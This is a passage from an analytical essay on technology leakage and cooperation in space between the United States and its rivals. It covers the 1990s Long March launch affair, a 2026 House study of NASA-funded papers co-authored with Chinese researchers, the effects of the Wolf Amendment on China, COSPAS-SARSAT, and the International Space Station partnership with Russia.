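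Loral denied that it had given China guidance technology. It said that Chinese investigators had found the fault themselves, and that the fault, a defective solder joint, was a low-technology matter. John Spratt, a Democrat on Cox's committee who had voted for the report, urged readers to keep its findings in perspective. In December 1999 Stanford University scholars argued, in an assessment edited by the physicist Michael May, that the committee had got some important facts wrong and drawn unwarranted conclusions.

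The critics have a good case on the fairing. A single-warhead missile normally carries its warhead exposed on the nose, so a better satellite fairing would help only if China built missiles that covered their warheads with something similar. Concerns about the guidance review are harder to dismiss. Even if the fault was only a bad joint, engineers looking in the wrong place benefit from being told so, and they learn a way to investigate failures in any rocket. *The New York Times* reported in 1998 that a classified Pentagon assessment had found harm to national security.

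China's Long March rockets flew without a failure from October 1996 to August 2009, as one would expect if American advice had helped. But Chinese managers had also overhauled their quality control after the crashes, and nobody outside China can separate the two effects.

American engineers helped diagnose the Long March crash, whereas before Apollo–Soyuz, Soviet engineers investigated the Soyuz 11 accident themselves and the Americans judged whether their explanation was good enough. A customer can demand a convincing explanation without helping to produce it, though insurers may not be satisfied until someone they trust has examined the rocket.

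### What the House study counted

Academic research involves far more people. For *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, published in May 2026, staff of the House Select Committee on China searched Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, for papers that mentioned NASA in their acknowledgements and had authors in both the United States and China but nowhere else. They checked the authors by hand and kept only papers that gave a NASA grant number or said NASA had funded the research. They left out papers that only used NASA data and papers with very long author lists.

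The search found more than 2,000 papers from the previous ten years, though the committee acknowledges that NASA did not directly fund all of them. After its review, the committee reported "hundreds" of potential violations of the Wolf Amendment but gave no exact number. It contrasted this figure with NASA's fewer than 50 certifications.

The reliability of these numbers is unclear. One of the study's notes describes a search for papers with up to 25 authors, from 2015 to the start of 2026. Another gives a limit of ten authors and the period 2015–2016, which may be a misprint. The House Select Committee on China's *Examples of NASA-Funded Research and Collaborations of Concern*, an earlier appendix, puts the number of such collaborations at more than a thousand. The committee identifies specific papers and grants in 21 case studies, which others can check. But "hundreds" is a rough count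 of papers that may have broken a rule, and it does not show how many passed on something harmful.

The case studies range from a paper on tides in WASP-12, a distant star with a giant planet, to one comparing the growth of cities with the spread of street lighting. The committee describes a third paper as research on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, but its title shows that it is about high-frequency trading. The paper acknowledges a NASA grant to the University of Michigan, although none of its authors appears to have worked there.

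Other papers give more cause for concern. In 2025 researchers in Texas and Arizona published work on automated decision-making with colleagues from two Chinese universities. One was Beihang, which the US government put on an export blacklist in 2001 for its work on rockets and drones. The US Navy had supported the research under a grant for planning missions by swarms of autonomous systems that could withstand attack, and NASA had supported it under a grant for autonomous cargo aircraft. An export official might reasonably want to know what the Beihang researchers learned from the work.

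### Why a shared paper does not prove a harmful leak

Co-authorship shows that people contributed to the same work, but not what they shared with each other. The Chinese author may have contributed the valuable part, or the Chinese and American authors may have divided the work so that neither side saw much of the other's. In the city lighting paper, the author from the University of Hong Kong did much of the software, data handling and analysis, so the Americans received a good deal of help.

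Institutional affiliations can also be misleading. A 2020 paper on gene sequencing has a co-author at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does a great deal of military research, but that affiliation alone does not make the sequencing work dangerous. Two researchers at Texas A&M University also listed Chinese institutions, but the committee concedes that postdoctoral researchers often keep such ties from earlier jobs.

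The University of Delaware case, which the university settled in 2024, involves more than a shared paper. The university had allegedly failed to disclose the Chinese ties of a professor who worked on satellite radar images. The NASA grant dated from June 2020. The committee then found Chinese documents naming him as scientific lead for China's first low-cost small radar satellite, and concluded that this work appeared to overlap in time with his American research. The NASA grant could plausibly have contributed to a useful Chinese capability, but the committee only raises the question of whether the American research helped, and the overlap in dates doesn't show that it did.

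NASA confirmed a disclosure failure at Arizona State University, which led a project with Stanford. The university had repeatedly certified that the project involved no Chinese collaboration, then reported a 2024 paper with Chinese co-authors as one of its results. A Stanford scientist on the project had also failed to disclose a post at a research centre belonging to China's main nuclear weapons complex. In a February 2026 letter to NASA, Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, said the work relied on Chinese state infrastructure. If they are right, the American side also gained access to that infrastructure.

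The select committee rejects the distinction between co-authorship and collaboration. It accepts that some co-authors contribute more than others, but says that every author contributes intellectually to the work. Researchers use their papers to win grants and promotions, so they can't plausibly call the same papers meaningless when investigators ask about them. If someone added their names without permission, they should ask the journal for a correction.

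It also points out that law enforcement officers have used publication records for years to find undisclosed foreign ties, and have cited them in search warrant applications. Some Chinese recruitment contracts require scientists to publish with colleagues in China, so a joint paper may be a sign of a hidden obligation. These are good reasons to treat a joint paper as a lead, but measuring any damage would require finding out what the co-authors shared.

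The committee's best-known example of damage comes from outside NASA. At Duke University, a Chinese doctoral student worked on Air Force-funded materials that could hide objects from microwaves, and encouraged his laboratory to collaborate with one in China. According to the committee, he allegedly passed on proprietary research, and a Chinese production line later made related materials that probably went into stealth fighters. Prosecutors never charged him. If the account is right, the research leaked through years of close work in the laboratory, and only part of it appeared in a joint paper.

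The committee puts the burden of proof on supporters of cooperation, yet it describes China's gains as diffuse and "often difficult to quantify". If those gains are too diffuse to measure, the committee cannot be confident that they exceed America's.

### What NASA changed

NASA acknowledged to the committee that its research security had been deficient. It had done little to monitor grants after awarding them, and its programme managers did not systematically check the papers that researchers listed in their progress reports to NASA, which included many of the suspect papers.

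The agency has since begun using software to look for undisclosed ties, alongside the new research security office and stricter grant terms. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar (2026) told a July hearing that NASA had also suspended active awards that appeared to break its requirements or federal law. According to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*, NASA withholds further grant instalments while a project involves people affiliated with China. The university can ask NASA to resume payments once those ties have ended.

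Investigators are still bringing cases. The NASA inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers April to September, includes a $2.1 million settlement with an Ohio university over an employee's alleged failure to disclose ties to China. Such penalties give universities a reason to check what their researchers sign. But NASA can suspend a grant or recover the money without finding out what a Chinese partner has already learned.

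### Which channel leaked most

The best-documented leak came from commercial launches. Companies gave the Chinese specific technical advice about rockets that had failed, and the State Department penalised those companies. The advice had at least a plausible military use. Nothing comparable has come to light about Apollo–Soyuz. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment had already reported a general belief that active commercial dealings were more likely than scientific exchanges to help the Soviets absorb and improve on Western technology. A company with a satellite waiting to fly has a strong reason to help fix its partner's rocket.

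Research may have leaked more technology in total, since it involves many more people over many more years, but no one has measured how much. In October 2026, the House Select Committee on China released *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) alongside more than 700 pages of investigative records from the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. The records mainly document jobs, payments and recruitment contracts that researchers hid from their funders, and do not measure how much technology leaked.

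Chinese military records would be the best evidence of what China used, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. A more practical approach is to take a random sample of the joint papers and ask technical experts what each side contributed, what the authors shared but did not publish, and whether Chinese weapons researchers later built on the work. The select committee already wants investigators to question American scientists about the benefits they claim from working with China, and the investigators could also ask what the scientists' Chinese partners learned.

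## Whether exclusion held China back

Keeping know-how from a rival matters only if the rival needs it and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Supporters of the Wolf Amendment therefore expect China's space programme to have been slower, or at least more expensive, than it would have been with American help. Critics expect that exclusion led China to do without the United States and recruit its own partners. Both could be right, because becoming self-reliant can be slow and expensive.

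### The record since 2011

When Congress passed the amendment in April 2011, China had launched three crews and put two probes into orbit around the Moon. It had not landed anything on another world. Its main achievements since then are these:

| Date | Achievement |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Launched Tiangong-1, a small test laboratory |
| December 2013 | Landed Chang'e-3 and a rover on the Moon |
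| January 2019 | Made the first landing on the Moon's far side, with Chang'e-4 |
| December 2020 | Brought back 1,731 grams of Moon rock and soil with Chang'e-5 |
| April 2021 | Launched the first module of the Tiangong space station |
| May 2021 | Landed a rover on Mars with Tianwen-1 |
| November 2022 | Finished assembling Tiangong from three modules |
| June 2024 | Brought back the first samples from the far side, with Chang'e-6 |

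Crews have lived on Tiangong continuously since June 2022. In November 2026 Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan became the first foreigner to fly on a Chinese spacecraft, according to Smith's *First Pakistani Astronaut Enroute to Tiangong* (2026). One of the astronauts already on board was halfway through China's first year-long mission.

China's plans for the Moon are less advanced. In March 2021 it agreed with Russia to build an International Lunar Research Station near the south pole. The Chang'e-7 probe was to survey the area first, but in August 2026 engineers rolled it back from the launch pad and gave up on launching it that year. *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?* (David, 2026) cites a tropical storm and the short season of good sunlight at the landing site, which lasts only about 100 days a year by one Chinese estimate.

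For the crewed landing, one Long March 10 rocket will carry a lander to the Moon and another will carry three astronauts, two of whom will land. Global Times' *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026) lists the tests completed by the start of November, including two escape tests of the crew ship and a practice landing and take-off by the lander. The hardest tests are still to come, and Smith's *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (2026) reports a schedule of three uncrewed flights: the crew ship in Earth orbit in 2027, the lander on the Moon in 2028 and a full rehearsal in 2029. Chinese officials have promised a landing "before 2030", so this schedule leaves almost no time for delays.

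### The pace before and after the law

China launched three crews in the seven and a half years before the amendment and fifteen in the fifteen and a half years after it. The rate rose from about two every five years to almost one a year. All five of China's landings on the Moon and Mars also came after 2011.

These figures show that China could manage without NASA, contrary to the strongest form of the supporters' prediction. But exclusion may still have delayed China, because a programme that has learned to launch crews will usually launch more of them even if it could have moved faster with help.

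Plans made before the law give a better comparison. In September 2010 the Chinese government approved a space station to be ready around 2020, and it was ready two years late. Chang'e-5 was planned for 2017 and flew three years late. Much of this delay came from the Long March 5, the heavy rocket that both projects needed, which failed in July 2017 because of an engine fault and did not fly again until December 2019.

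A supporter of exclusion could cite those two and a half years as evidence that it slowed China. Chinese engineers had American help after the 1996 Long March crash but none in 2017, when an outside review might well have saved some time. But even without the Wolf Amendment, export controls tightened after the launch scandals of the 1990s would have kept American companies from providing one. A two-year delay is also ordinary for a space station. NASA's return to the Moon, originally due in 2024, is now due in 2028.

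NASA's delay also matters because the amendment's supporters care about how the United States compares with China, and refusing to help China cannot preserve an American lead if the United States slows down for its own reasons. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants Americans to reach the Moon before the Chinese, and he blames the close race on institutional inertia and decades of American decisions. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Competing for the Upper Hand in the Ultimate High Ground* (2025) warned that China was on course to match the United States in most areas of space power.

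Warnings about the United States' shrinking lead in space may overstate the loss. Moltz (2019) argued in *The Changing Dynamics of Twenty-First-Century Space Power* that comparisons of state programmes leave out commercial innovation, where the United States is strongest.

### What else changed

The amendment's effect on China cannot be known, because there is no way to observe how China's space program would have developed if NASA had been free to work with it after 2011. The nearest substitute is India, another large Asian country, which has cooperated with NASA for years. India landed a probe on the Moon in 2023 but had not launched a crew of its own by the time China finished Tiangong. India also spends far less on space, so the comparison does not show that working with NASA slows a country down. Conclusions about how exclusion affected China require the same caution.

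Export controls could have slowed China's space programme in these years, and more money could have sped it up, so its pace alone doesn't show the amendment's effect. American export controls barred far more technology than the amendment did. In 2014 Washington relaxed them for many commercial satellites but kept the ban on sending them to China. China's economy more than doubled in dollar terms between 2011 and 2024, and the government gave space a high priority, though it publishes no full budget that would show how much more it spent.

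Russian help does not fully match either side's prediction. China began buying Russian technology for crewed flight long before Congress acted, so it had an alternative to NASA from the start. It later learned the risks of relying on a partner when its first Mars probe, Yinghuo-1, launched in November 2011 aboard a Russian spacecraft that never left Earth orbit. China then built Tianwen-1 and launched it on its own rocket. The failed mission with Russia probably did more to make China's Mars programme self-reliant than the US refusal to cooperate.

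China's plans for its own space station predate the Wolf Amendment, which critics often blame for them. The government set a station as a long-term goal in 1992 and approved it seven months before the amendment passed. The critics' argument is stronger when applied to American policy in general. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said his country hoped to join the International Space Station, and the United States showed little interest. But China might have wanted its own station anyway, for the prestige or to avoid depending on partners who could change their minds.

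### The study of 1,764 space arrangements

If exclusion works through partnerships, it should affect who signs agreements with whom. Morin and Tepper (2023), in *Global Studies Quarterly*, collected 1,764 international space arrangements, ranging from treaties to industry standards. All were written, voluntary arrangements between space organisations from at least two countries. They also interviewed 52 people who work in the field.

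American organisations had joined 879 of the arrangements and Chinese ones 403. About 57 percent of the American commitments were legally binding, while 81 percent of the Chinese ones were not, and many of those expressed little more than goodwill. Counting only bilateral treaties between governments, the United States had 138 partners and China 48.

Morin and Tepper say the gap is widening, because since 2010 American organisations have joined about 40 arrangements a year and Chinese ones about 18. The difference between the two totals is growing, but the ratio is 2.2 to 1 both since 2010 and over the whole period since 1957. If the amendment had cut China off from partners it used to have, the ratio should have risen. However, China's rapid growth may have been enough to lower the ratio without the amendment, in which case exclusion kept China from catching up.

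The interviews give better evidence of how exclusion works. Heads and lawyers of space companies in third countries said they feared breaking American export rules, which can apply to any foreign product with an American part. They felt they had to choose between the United States and China, and chose the United States because almost every space project contains American components. At least thirty American agreements also forbid the other country to pass technology to third parties that don't comply with US export rules. More than twenty-six agreements between other countries contain similar terms, some copied word for word.

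This evidence supports the view that exclusion has deprived China of partners, but most of it concerns export controls. The Wolf Amendment closes off NASA, the most attractive partner in the field, and may signal to others that working with China is unwelcome, but it does not threaten European companies with penalties.

Some of the reasons for China's thinner network are unrelated to US policy. People told Morin and Tepper that negotiations with Chinese organisations were long and difficult, and that the Chinese seemed reluctant to share data. One did not use Chinese data at all because of doubts about its reliability. The Chinese government had also made self-reliance a goal early on, which gave it less reason to look for partners who could contribute much.

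The critics also predicted that China would build a rival bloc, and this has come true in a weak form. When Morin and Tepper wrote, four countries had joined China and Russia in the lunar research station: Venezuela, Pakistan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Twenty-nine had signed the Artemis Accords, the American principles for exploring the Moon, including nearly all the world's largest economies. Both groups have grown since, and Thailand and Senegal now belong to both.

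Europe is a more important test, since it has money and technology that China could use. European astronauts trained with Chinese ones in 2017 and hoped to visit Tiangong, but in January 2023 the head of the European Space Agency said the agency had neither the budget nor the political approval to take part. Smaller projects still went ahead, such as the French, Italian and Swedish instruments that Chang'e-6 carried to the Moon. China has thus kept some access to advanced partners for science but lost it for crewed flight. Stroikos (2026), in *Empire of the stars—Not yet?*, calls China a "partial" great power in space and asks whether it can convert its capabilities into influence. Judging by its partnerships, it has done so only to a limited extent.

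### Moon rock in 1971 and in 2025

Exclusion has had drawbacks for the United States too, most clearly in access to Moon rock. George Low and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to exchange lunar samples in January 1971, on the same trip to Moscow when Low proposed docking existing spacecraft. That June, NASA gave the Soviets about 3 grams from each of its first two Moon landings and received about 3 grams from Luna 16, a Soviet robotic probe. The two sides made further exchanges after later Luna missions.

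The exchange of lunar samples suited rivals unusually well because each side got rock from places it had not visited, and neither had to share its rocket technology. It also let the Soviet Union appear as an equal, although Luna 16 had brought back only about 100 grams and the two Apollo landings more than 50 kilograms.

In May 1978 the United States gave China a gram of Moon rock from Apollo 17, which Zbigniew Brzezinski presented to the Chinese leadership in Beijing. Chinese scientists analysed half of it and put the rest on display. One of them, Ouyang Ziyuan, later became chief scientist of the Chang'e programme. He learned geology from the rock but not how to build a lander, so a critic of cooperation would have a weak case for calling it a gift to a future competitor.

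The Chang'e-5 samples were valuable to Americans because they came from lava about two billion years old, at least a billion years younger than the lava samples from Apollo and Luna. In January 2021, Chinese officials said that a share for American scientists would depend on a change in US policy, according to *Chinese mission returned nearly 4 pounds of lunar samples* (Clark, 2021). China opened applications to foreigners in November 2023 and had received 24 from 11 countries and international organisations by the end of that year.

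NASA then allowed researchers it funds to apply. Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #156*, a newsletter on lunar exploration, describes this as an exception that NASA secured from Congress, though the law does not require Congress to approve a Wolf certification. Chinese officials interviewed the American applicants by video. The applicants included Ryan Zeigler, who looks after NASA's Apollo samples, according to Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #223*.

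NASA and the Chinese space agency still had to agree on the terms of the loan, and they failed. Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples* mentions only "unresolved issues", so outsiders cannot tell which side was more at fault. Without an agreement, the ban on NASA money applied again. In April 2025 China nevertheless chose seven institutions in six countries to borrow samples, including two American universities, Brown and Stony Brook. Timothy Glotch of Stony Brook told David that he could not spend NASA funds on the work, and his university paid instead. *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners* reports that public funding bodies paid for the research in the other countries.

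The two governments achieved less than was managed in 1971, and scientists had to work around them. The new arrangement was also one-sided. Science (2025) notes that congressional restrictions have kept Chinese researchers from getting NASA's Moon samples. China could therefore appear generous while giving up very little, since a typical loan is tiny. The British scientist Mahesh Anand, for example, borrowed 60 milligrams.

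It is hard to find any security benefit to offset this. NASA could clear the research only if it met the "no risk" test, and the laboratory work was much the same whether NASA or Stony Brook paid for it. The scientific loss was modest, though, because two American universities got samples anyway and Chinese scientists publish many of their results.

The losses from exclusion may grow with the Chang'e-6 samples, the only ones anyone has from the far side of the Moon. ABC News' *China calls on scientists of all nations to study lunar samples* reported that when China invited foreign scientists to study them in June 2024, Bian Zhigang, a senior Chinese space official, said the obstacle to working with the United States stemmed from the Wolf Amendment.

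### Keeping spacecraft apart

The two agencies have cooperated more successfully on avoiding collisions between their spacecraft. When Tianwen-1 entered orbit around Mars in February 2021, NASA had three working orbiters there and did not know the Chinese probe's exact path. Early that year the agencies exchanged orbital data so that each could check for possible collisions. The data gave the spacecraft's predicted positions but no details of how they worked. NASA made similar arrangements with the other agencies that had spacecraft at Mars.

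Two years earlier, NASA had told Congress about another limited contact. China supplied the time and place of the Chang'e-4 landing, and NASA tried to use an existing lunar orbiter to observe the dust raised by the landing. The orbiter was in the wrong position during the landing, but it photographed the site later.

In Earth orbit, communication has been poorer. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Tiangong had twice had to dodge SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had not seen a serious enough risk to send a warning, and that it knew of no earlier attempt by China to raise the matter with it. The Wolf Amendment did not cause this lack of communication, since it applies to neither SpaceX nor the US military, which tracks objects in orbit and sends out collision warnings.

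In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who led NASA's work on keeping space safe to use, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had for the first time written to NASA offering to move its satellite to avoid a possible collision. For years NASA had sent such notes to the Chinese when two satellites seemed likely to pass too close, asking them not to maneuver while NASA moved its own. China had become able to track these risks and willing to act on them, and NASA's engineers could leave their satellite on its existing course.

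## What the successful projects had in common

NASA and China's space agency managed to exchange orbital data, although they could not agree on a loan of Moon rock. American and Soviet engineers docked two ships in 1975 and never flew the sequel. Six conditions might explain why some projects between rivals succeed and others fail:

- a clean interface
- no new sensitive technology handed over
- roughly equal visible benefit for both sides
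- a leading state that does not fear being overtaken through the project
- one accountable agency on each side
- national leaders who want the project

Apollo–Soyuz suggests most of these conditions, so a fair test of them requires other projects. The COSPAS–SARSAT rescue satellites began operating in 1982, when U.S.–Soviet relations were close to their worst, and the International Space Station has lasted for decades without meeting some of the conditions.

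### Finding a crash from orbit

In 1979 NASA, the Soviet merchant marine ministry and agencies from Canada and France signed a memorandum on using satellites to find aircraft and ships in distress. COSPAS was the Soviet part, and SARSAT was the joint work of the other three. NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, carried the SARSAT equipment on its weather satellites. Canada supplied the units that relayed signals and France the units that processed them. The Soviets put their own equipment on their own satellites.

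The Office of Technology Assessment describes how the system worked:

1. An aircraft or ship in trouble sends out a radio signal from a beacon no stronger than a garage-door opener.
2. A satellite on a path that crosses near the poles picks up the signal and relays it to a ground station.
3. The ground station works out the beacon's position from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by the satellite's motion.
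4. A national control centre passes the position to the nearest rescue service.

If a beacon transmits at frequency f and the satellite is moving away from it at speed v, the satellite receives roughly f(1 − v/c), where c is the speed of light. When the satellite is approaching, v is negative and the received frequency is higher. For a beacon at 406 megahertz, the shift is at most about 9 kilohertz. The shift passes through zero when the satellite is closest, and it changes more suddenly the nearer the beacon is to the satellite's path. These measurements leave two possible positions, one on each side of the path, and a second pass usually shows which is correct.

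The first satellites also detected older beacons at 121.5 megahertz, which many aircraft already carried. They could locate these to within about 20 kilometres, and only while a ground station was in view. The new 406-megahertz beacons reduced the error to 2.5 kilometres, which made the search area 64 times smaller. Satellites could also store the new beacons' signals until they passed over a ground station, so the system could cover the whole globe.

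The partners had to agree on little more than frequencies and signal formats for each country's ground stations to be able to use every satellite. Receivers, processors and precise orbital data all had possible military uses, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that the two sides had exchanged no technology. Their contact consisted mainly of planning meetings and messages between control centres.

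### Why the rescue satellites outlasted the 1982 break

The Soviets launched the first COSPAS-SARSAT satellite in June 1982, a month after the United States let the space agreement lapse. Seawaves, a naval news site, dates the system's first rescue, in British Columbia, to 10 September. NOAA did not launch a satellite with SARSAT equipment until March 1983, so the satellite that helped find the survivors was Soviet. The American satellite failed in June 1984, and NOAA replaced it that December. For about half of its first two and a half years, the system depended entirely on Soviet satellites.

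The project outlasted the bilateral agreement because it had its own memorandum, which Canada and France had also signed. The Office of Technology Assessment credits its smooth running largely to its humanitarian purpose and the number of countries involved. Withdrawing would also have been an unusually damaging protest for the United States because it would have led to deaths, which are much harder to overlook than lost research. By 17 October 1984 the system had helped save 312 people, 156 of them in incidents that the United States reported.

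None of the people rescued came from the Soviet Union or its allies. More than 200,000 American civil aircraft carried beacons, but Soviet aircraft and ships did not routinely do so. The Soviets still joined the others in a new memorandum in October 1984 that committed them to provide the service until 1990, although a state that watched relative gains closely should have objected. Meanwhile, they left Reagan's offer of a simulated rescue in orbit unanswered. Robert Powell's argument explains their participation fairly well, because a rescued American sailor adds nothing to American military power. The Soviets also wanted a compatible system for their merchant fleet, and they could take credit for saving foreigners.

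By April 1985 about 374 people had been saved. Cospas-Sarsat (2026), the programme's own secretariat, now puts the total at at least 67,000, including 3,211 in 2024. False alarms remain a nuisance, with 29 activations for every real emergency.

China has become a full contributor. Slides published by UNOOSA, the United Nations space office, show that it joined as a user in 1992 and began running ground equipment in 1997. In November 2022, China and the four founding countries completed a declaration that added rescue equipment on six satellites of BeiDou, China's navigation system. Russia and the United States both agreed, nine months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. The Wolf Amendment did not prevent this because NOAA had led the American side since 1984 and the arrangement was multilateral.

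### American money for Russian engineers

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and its space programme soon ran short of money. In June 1992, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to fly a cosmonaut on the Shuttle and an astronaut to Mir, the Russian station. In 1993, President Bill Clinton's administration brought Russia into the planned International Space Station.

NASA paid for much of the Russian work. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) put NASA's purchases at nearly $650 million for fiscal years 1994 to 1997. This was by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian organisations at the time. The purchases broke Arnold Frutkin's old rule that each partner pays for its own part.

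American officials wanted the money to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home, because unemployed engineers might sell their skills to countries trying to build missiles. They also wanted Russia to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit missile exports. Russia had a contract to supply India with rocket engines and the technology to make them, and the United States had imposed sanctions over it in 1992. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the production technology. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin announced the space partnership that September.

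This was linkage too, but Washington offered a reward for one specific step, and Russia badly needed the money. It worked better than the protests of the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Washington asked the Soviet government to change much more and offered very little in return.

It is much less certain whether the payments kept engineers from helping other countries. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to help preserve jobs in at least some of Russia's main space centres, which would discourage engineers from taking their skills abroad and help keep Russia within the missile export rules. But NASA was still making the payments when this forecast was written, and an engineer could advise a foreign missile programme without leaving Russia. In 2000 Congress, worried about Russian help to Iran, restricted NASA's payments for the station. In 2005 it had to relax the rule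 so that NASA could buy seats on Soyuz.

The visits to Mir taught NASA much about long flights that it could not easily have learned elsewhere. Shuttles docked with the station nine times between 1995 and 1998, and seven Americans lived aboard. Americans were there in 1997 when a fire broke out and, four months later, when a cargo ship struck the station and punctured a module. Some members of Congress wanted to end the American stays, but NASA reviewed the risks and sent two more astronauts.

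### A station that neither side could run alone

The International Space Station started with a fairly clean division of hardware, since each country built modules that connected at docking ports. The exception was the first module, Zarya, which a Russian company built but the United States paid for and owned.

The station also depended on Russia for Zvezda, the module with the first living quarters and the main engines, which had to arrive before a crew could move in. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1995 that relying on Russia like this carried unprecedented risks, and that the United States could do little to make up for a failure. Zvezda reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, mainly because the Russian government had not paid for the work on time. NASA had meanwhile paid for a backup module that it never flew.

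The Russian and American halves of the International Space Station depend on each other for propulsion and power. The station slowly loses height because a little air drags on it even 400 kilometres up. Russian engines push it back up, using fuel that Russian Progress ships bring. American solar arrays produce most of the electricity and supply some of it to the Russian side. American gyroscopes hold the station at the right angle, but Russian thrusters have to help when the gyroscopes reach their limit.

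Neither the United States nor Russia can remove its modules from the International Space Station and leave. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030 (2026)* explains that at least one person from each country must be aboard at all times to run the linked segments. Spaceflight Now reported that a SpaceX cargo ship with extra engines had taken over some of the work of raising the station's orbit, which has made the United States somewhat less dependent on Russia.

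The station also left NASA dependent on Russia for transport. Between the last Shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz. NASA spent nearly $4 billion on Soyuz seats between 2006 and 2020, and its dependence put Russia in a strong position when relations worsened.

### Crimea, Ukraine and an air leak

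Relations turned bad in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government that April but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to reach the station. In May he said Russia would not keep it going after 2020, but the following year Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

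The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test. Rogozin, who by then ran the space agency Roscosmos, asked who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if the United States blocked cooperation. NASA and Roscosmos still agreed that July to fly crew members on each other's ships without payment. Later that month Rogozin's successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but the next April Morris (2023) reported that it would stay, in *Russia will continue supporting the International Space Station until 2028*.

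The Moscow Times (2025) notes that many Western countries cut other space partnerships with Roscosmos after the invasion. The European Space Agency pulled out of a joint Mars mission months before launch, even though its rover needed a Russian rocket and landing platform. The rover now has to wait until 2028. Dependence on Russia did not save that project, but the rover was still on the ground and could be delayed, whereas the station was in orbit with people aboard.

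Mutual dependence also exposes each partner to faults in the other's equipment. Air has been leaking for years from a tunnel at the end of the Russian segment, and NASA and Roscosmos disagree about the cause and the danger. On 5 June 2026 the leak grew from about one pound of air a day to two. South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) reports that NASA sent five of the seven crew members, including a Russian, into their Crew Dragon for about two hours in case they had to leave. Roscosmos said there was no immediate threat. In 1975 either country could have declined to board the other's ship if it judged it unsafe, but NASA's astronauts now live on the same station as the leaking tunnel.

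The partners extended the project despite the dispute. In July 2026 NASA's Jared Isaacman and Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, met at the Baikonur launch site. Russia agreed to support the station through 2030, as the other partners had years before, and to keep exchanging seats. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports a joint plan to end flights in late 2030 and talks on technical standards that both countries could use for their future stations.

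Even that end date may move. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* (2026) reported in October that Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners. A bill in Congress could have the same effect, according to ISS National Lab, which manages American research on the station. Russia launched another cargo ship to the station on 24 November (Wall, *Russia launches Progress cargo ship to the International Space Station*, 2026).

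### What replaced the broken conditions

The station most plainly failed to meet the condition of a clean interface, because the partners share the systems that keep it flying. It only partly met the condition of equal benefit. Russia was a full partner with its own segment, but for years it was also a contractor that needed American money. Some Americans objected to supporting an industry that had built Soviet missiles, while others believed officials had done enough to keep the money in civilian work.

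Money and mutual dependence made up for some of this. The payments gave Russia a reason to join, and once the modules were in orbit, both sides had a reason to stay. In 1975, however, the Soviet Union was America's equal in nuclear arms and its only rival in human spaceflight, so no American president could have paid Soviet rocket engineers hundreds of millions of dollars or let them control the engines of an American station.

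By 1993, American officials feared Russian weakness more than Russian strength. The Office of Technology Assessment stressed the dangers that Russia might fail to deliver, fall into political chaos or let its weapons experts move abroad. In Grieco's formula, a payment to Russia raises W, the partner's gain, which would be a reason to refuse if k were high. But k was now low, and steady work for Russian engineers also added to V, America's own gain, because it might keep missile know-how away from other countries.

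Russia became an adversary again in 2014, but helping to run the ageing International Space Station still gave it no prospect of overtaking the United States in space. That may be why American governments could punish Russia elsewhere and leave the station alone.

### The six conditions in five cases

The table compares these two cases with Apollo–Soyuz, the shelved plan to dock the Shuttle with a Salyut station, and American dealings with China since 2011. Several entries are judgements that another reader might make differently.

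| Condition | Apollo–Soyuz | Shuttle–Salyut | COSPAS–SARSAT | Shuttle–Mir and the station | United States and China since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean interface | Yes | Yes, as planned | Yes | No, shared propulsion and power | Only in small data exchanges |
| No new sensitive technology handed over | Mostly | In doubt | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in the few exchanges allowed |
| Roughly equal visible benefit | Yes | In doubt | No, none of the early rescues were Soviet | Partly | No large project to judge |
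| Leader not afraid of being overtaken | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| One accountable agency on each side | Partly, no Soviet equivalent of NASA | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, China runs crewed flight separately |
| National leaders want it | Yes | No, from 1978 | They allowed it | Yes at first, later they allowed it | Congress does not |
| Result | Flew in 1975 | Never flew | Working since 1982 | Working since the 1990s | A few small exchanges |

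**A clean interface was helpful but not necessary.** It allowed the Americans and Soviets to start work with little trust, and it limited what either side could learn from the other. But Shuttle–Salyut would also have had a clean interface, and the White House easily dropped the project. The International Space Station's shared systems made it riskier to begin and much harder to abandon, so a clean interface may suit a first project better than a permanent one.

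**Withholding sensitive technology may have been necessary for success.** All three successful projects came close to doing so. For the station, the United States bought many important components from Russia, including docking units and the Zarya module. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials screened the projects beforehand and would have blocked any that plainly gave away missile technology.

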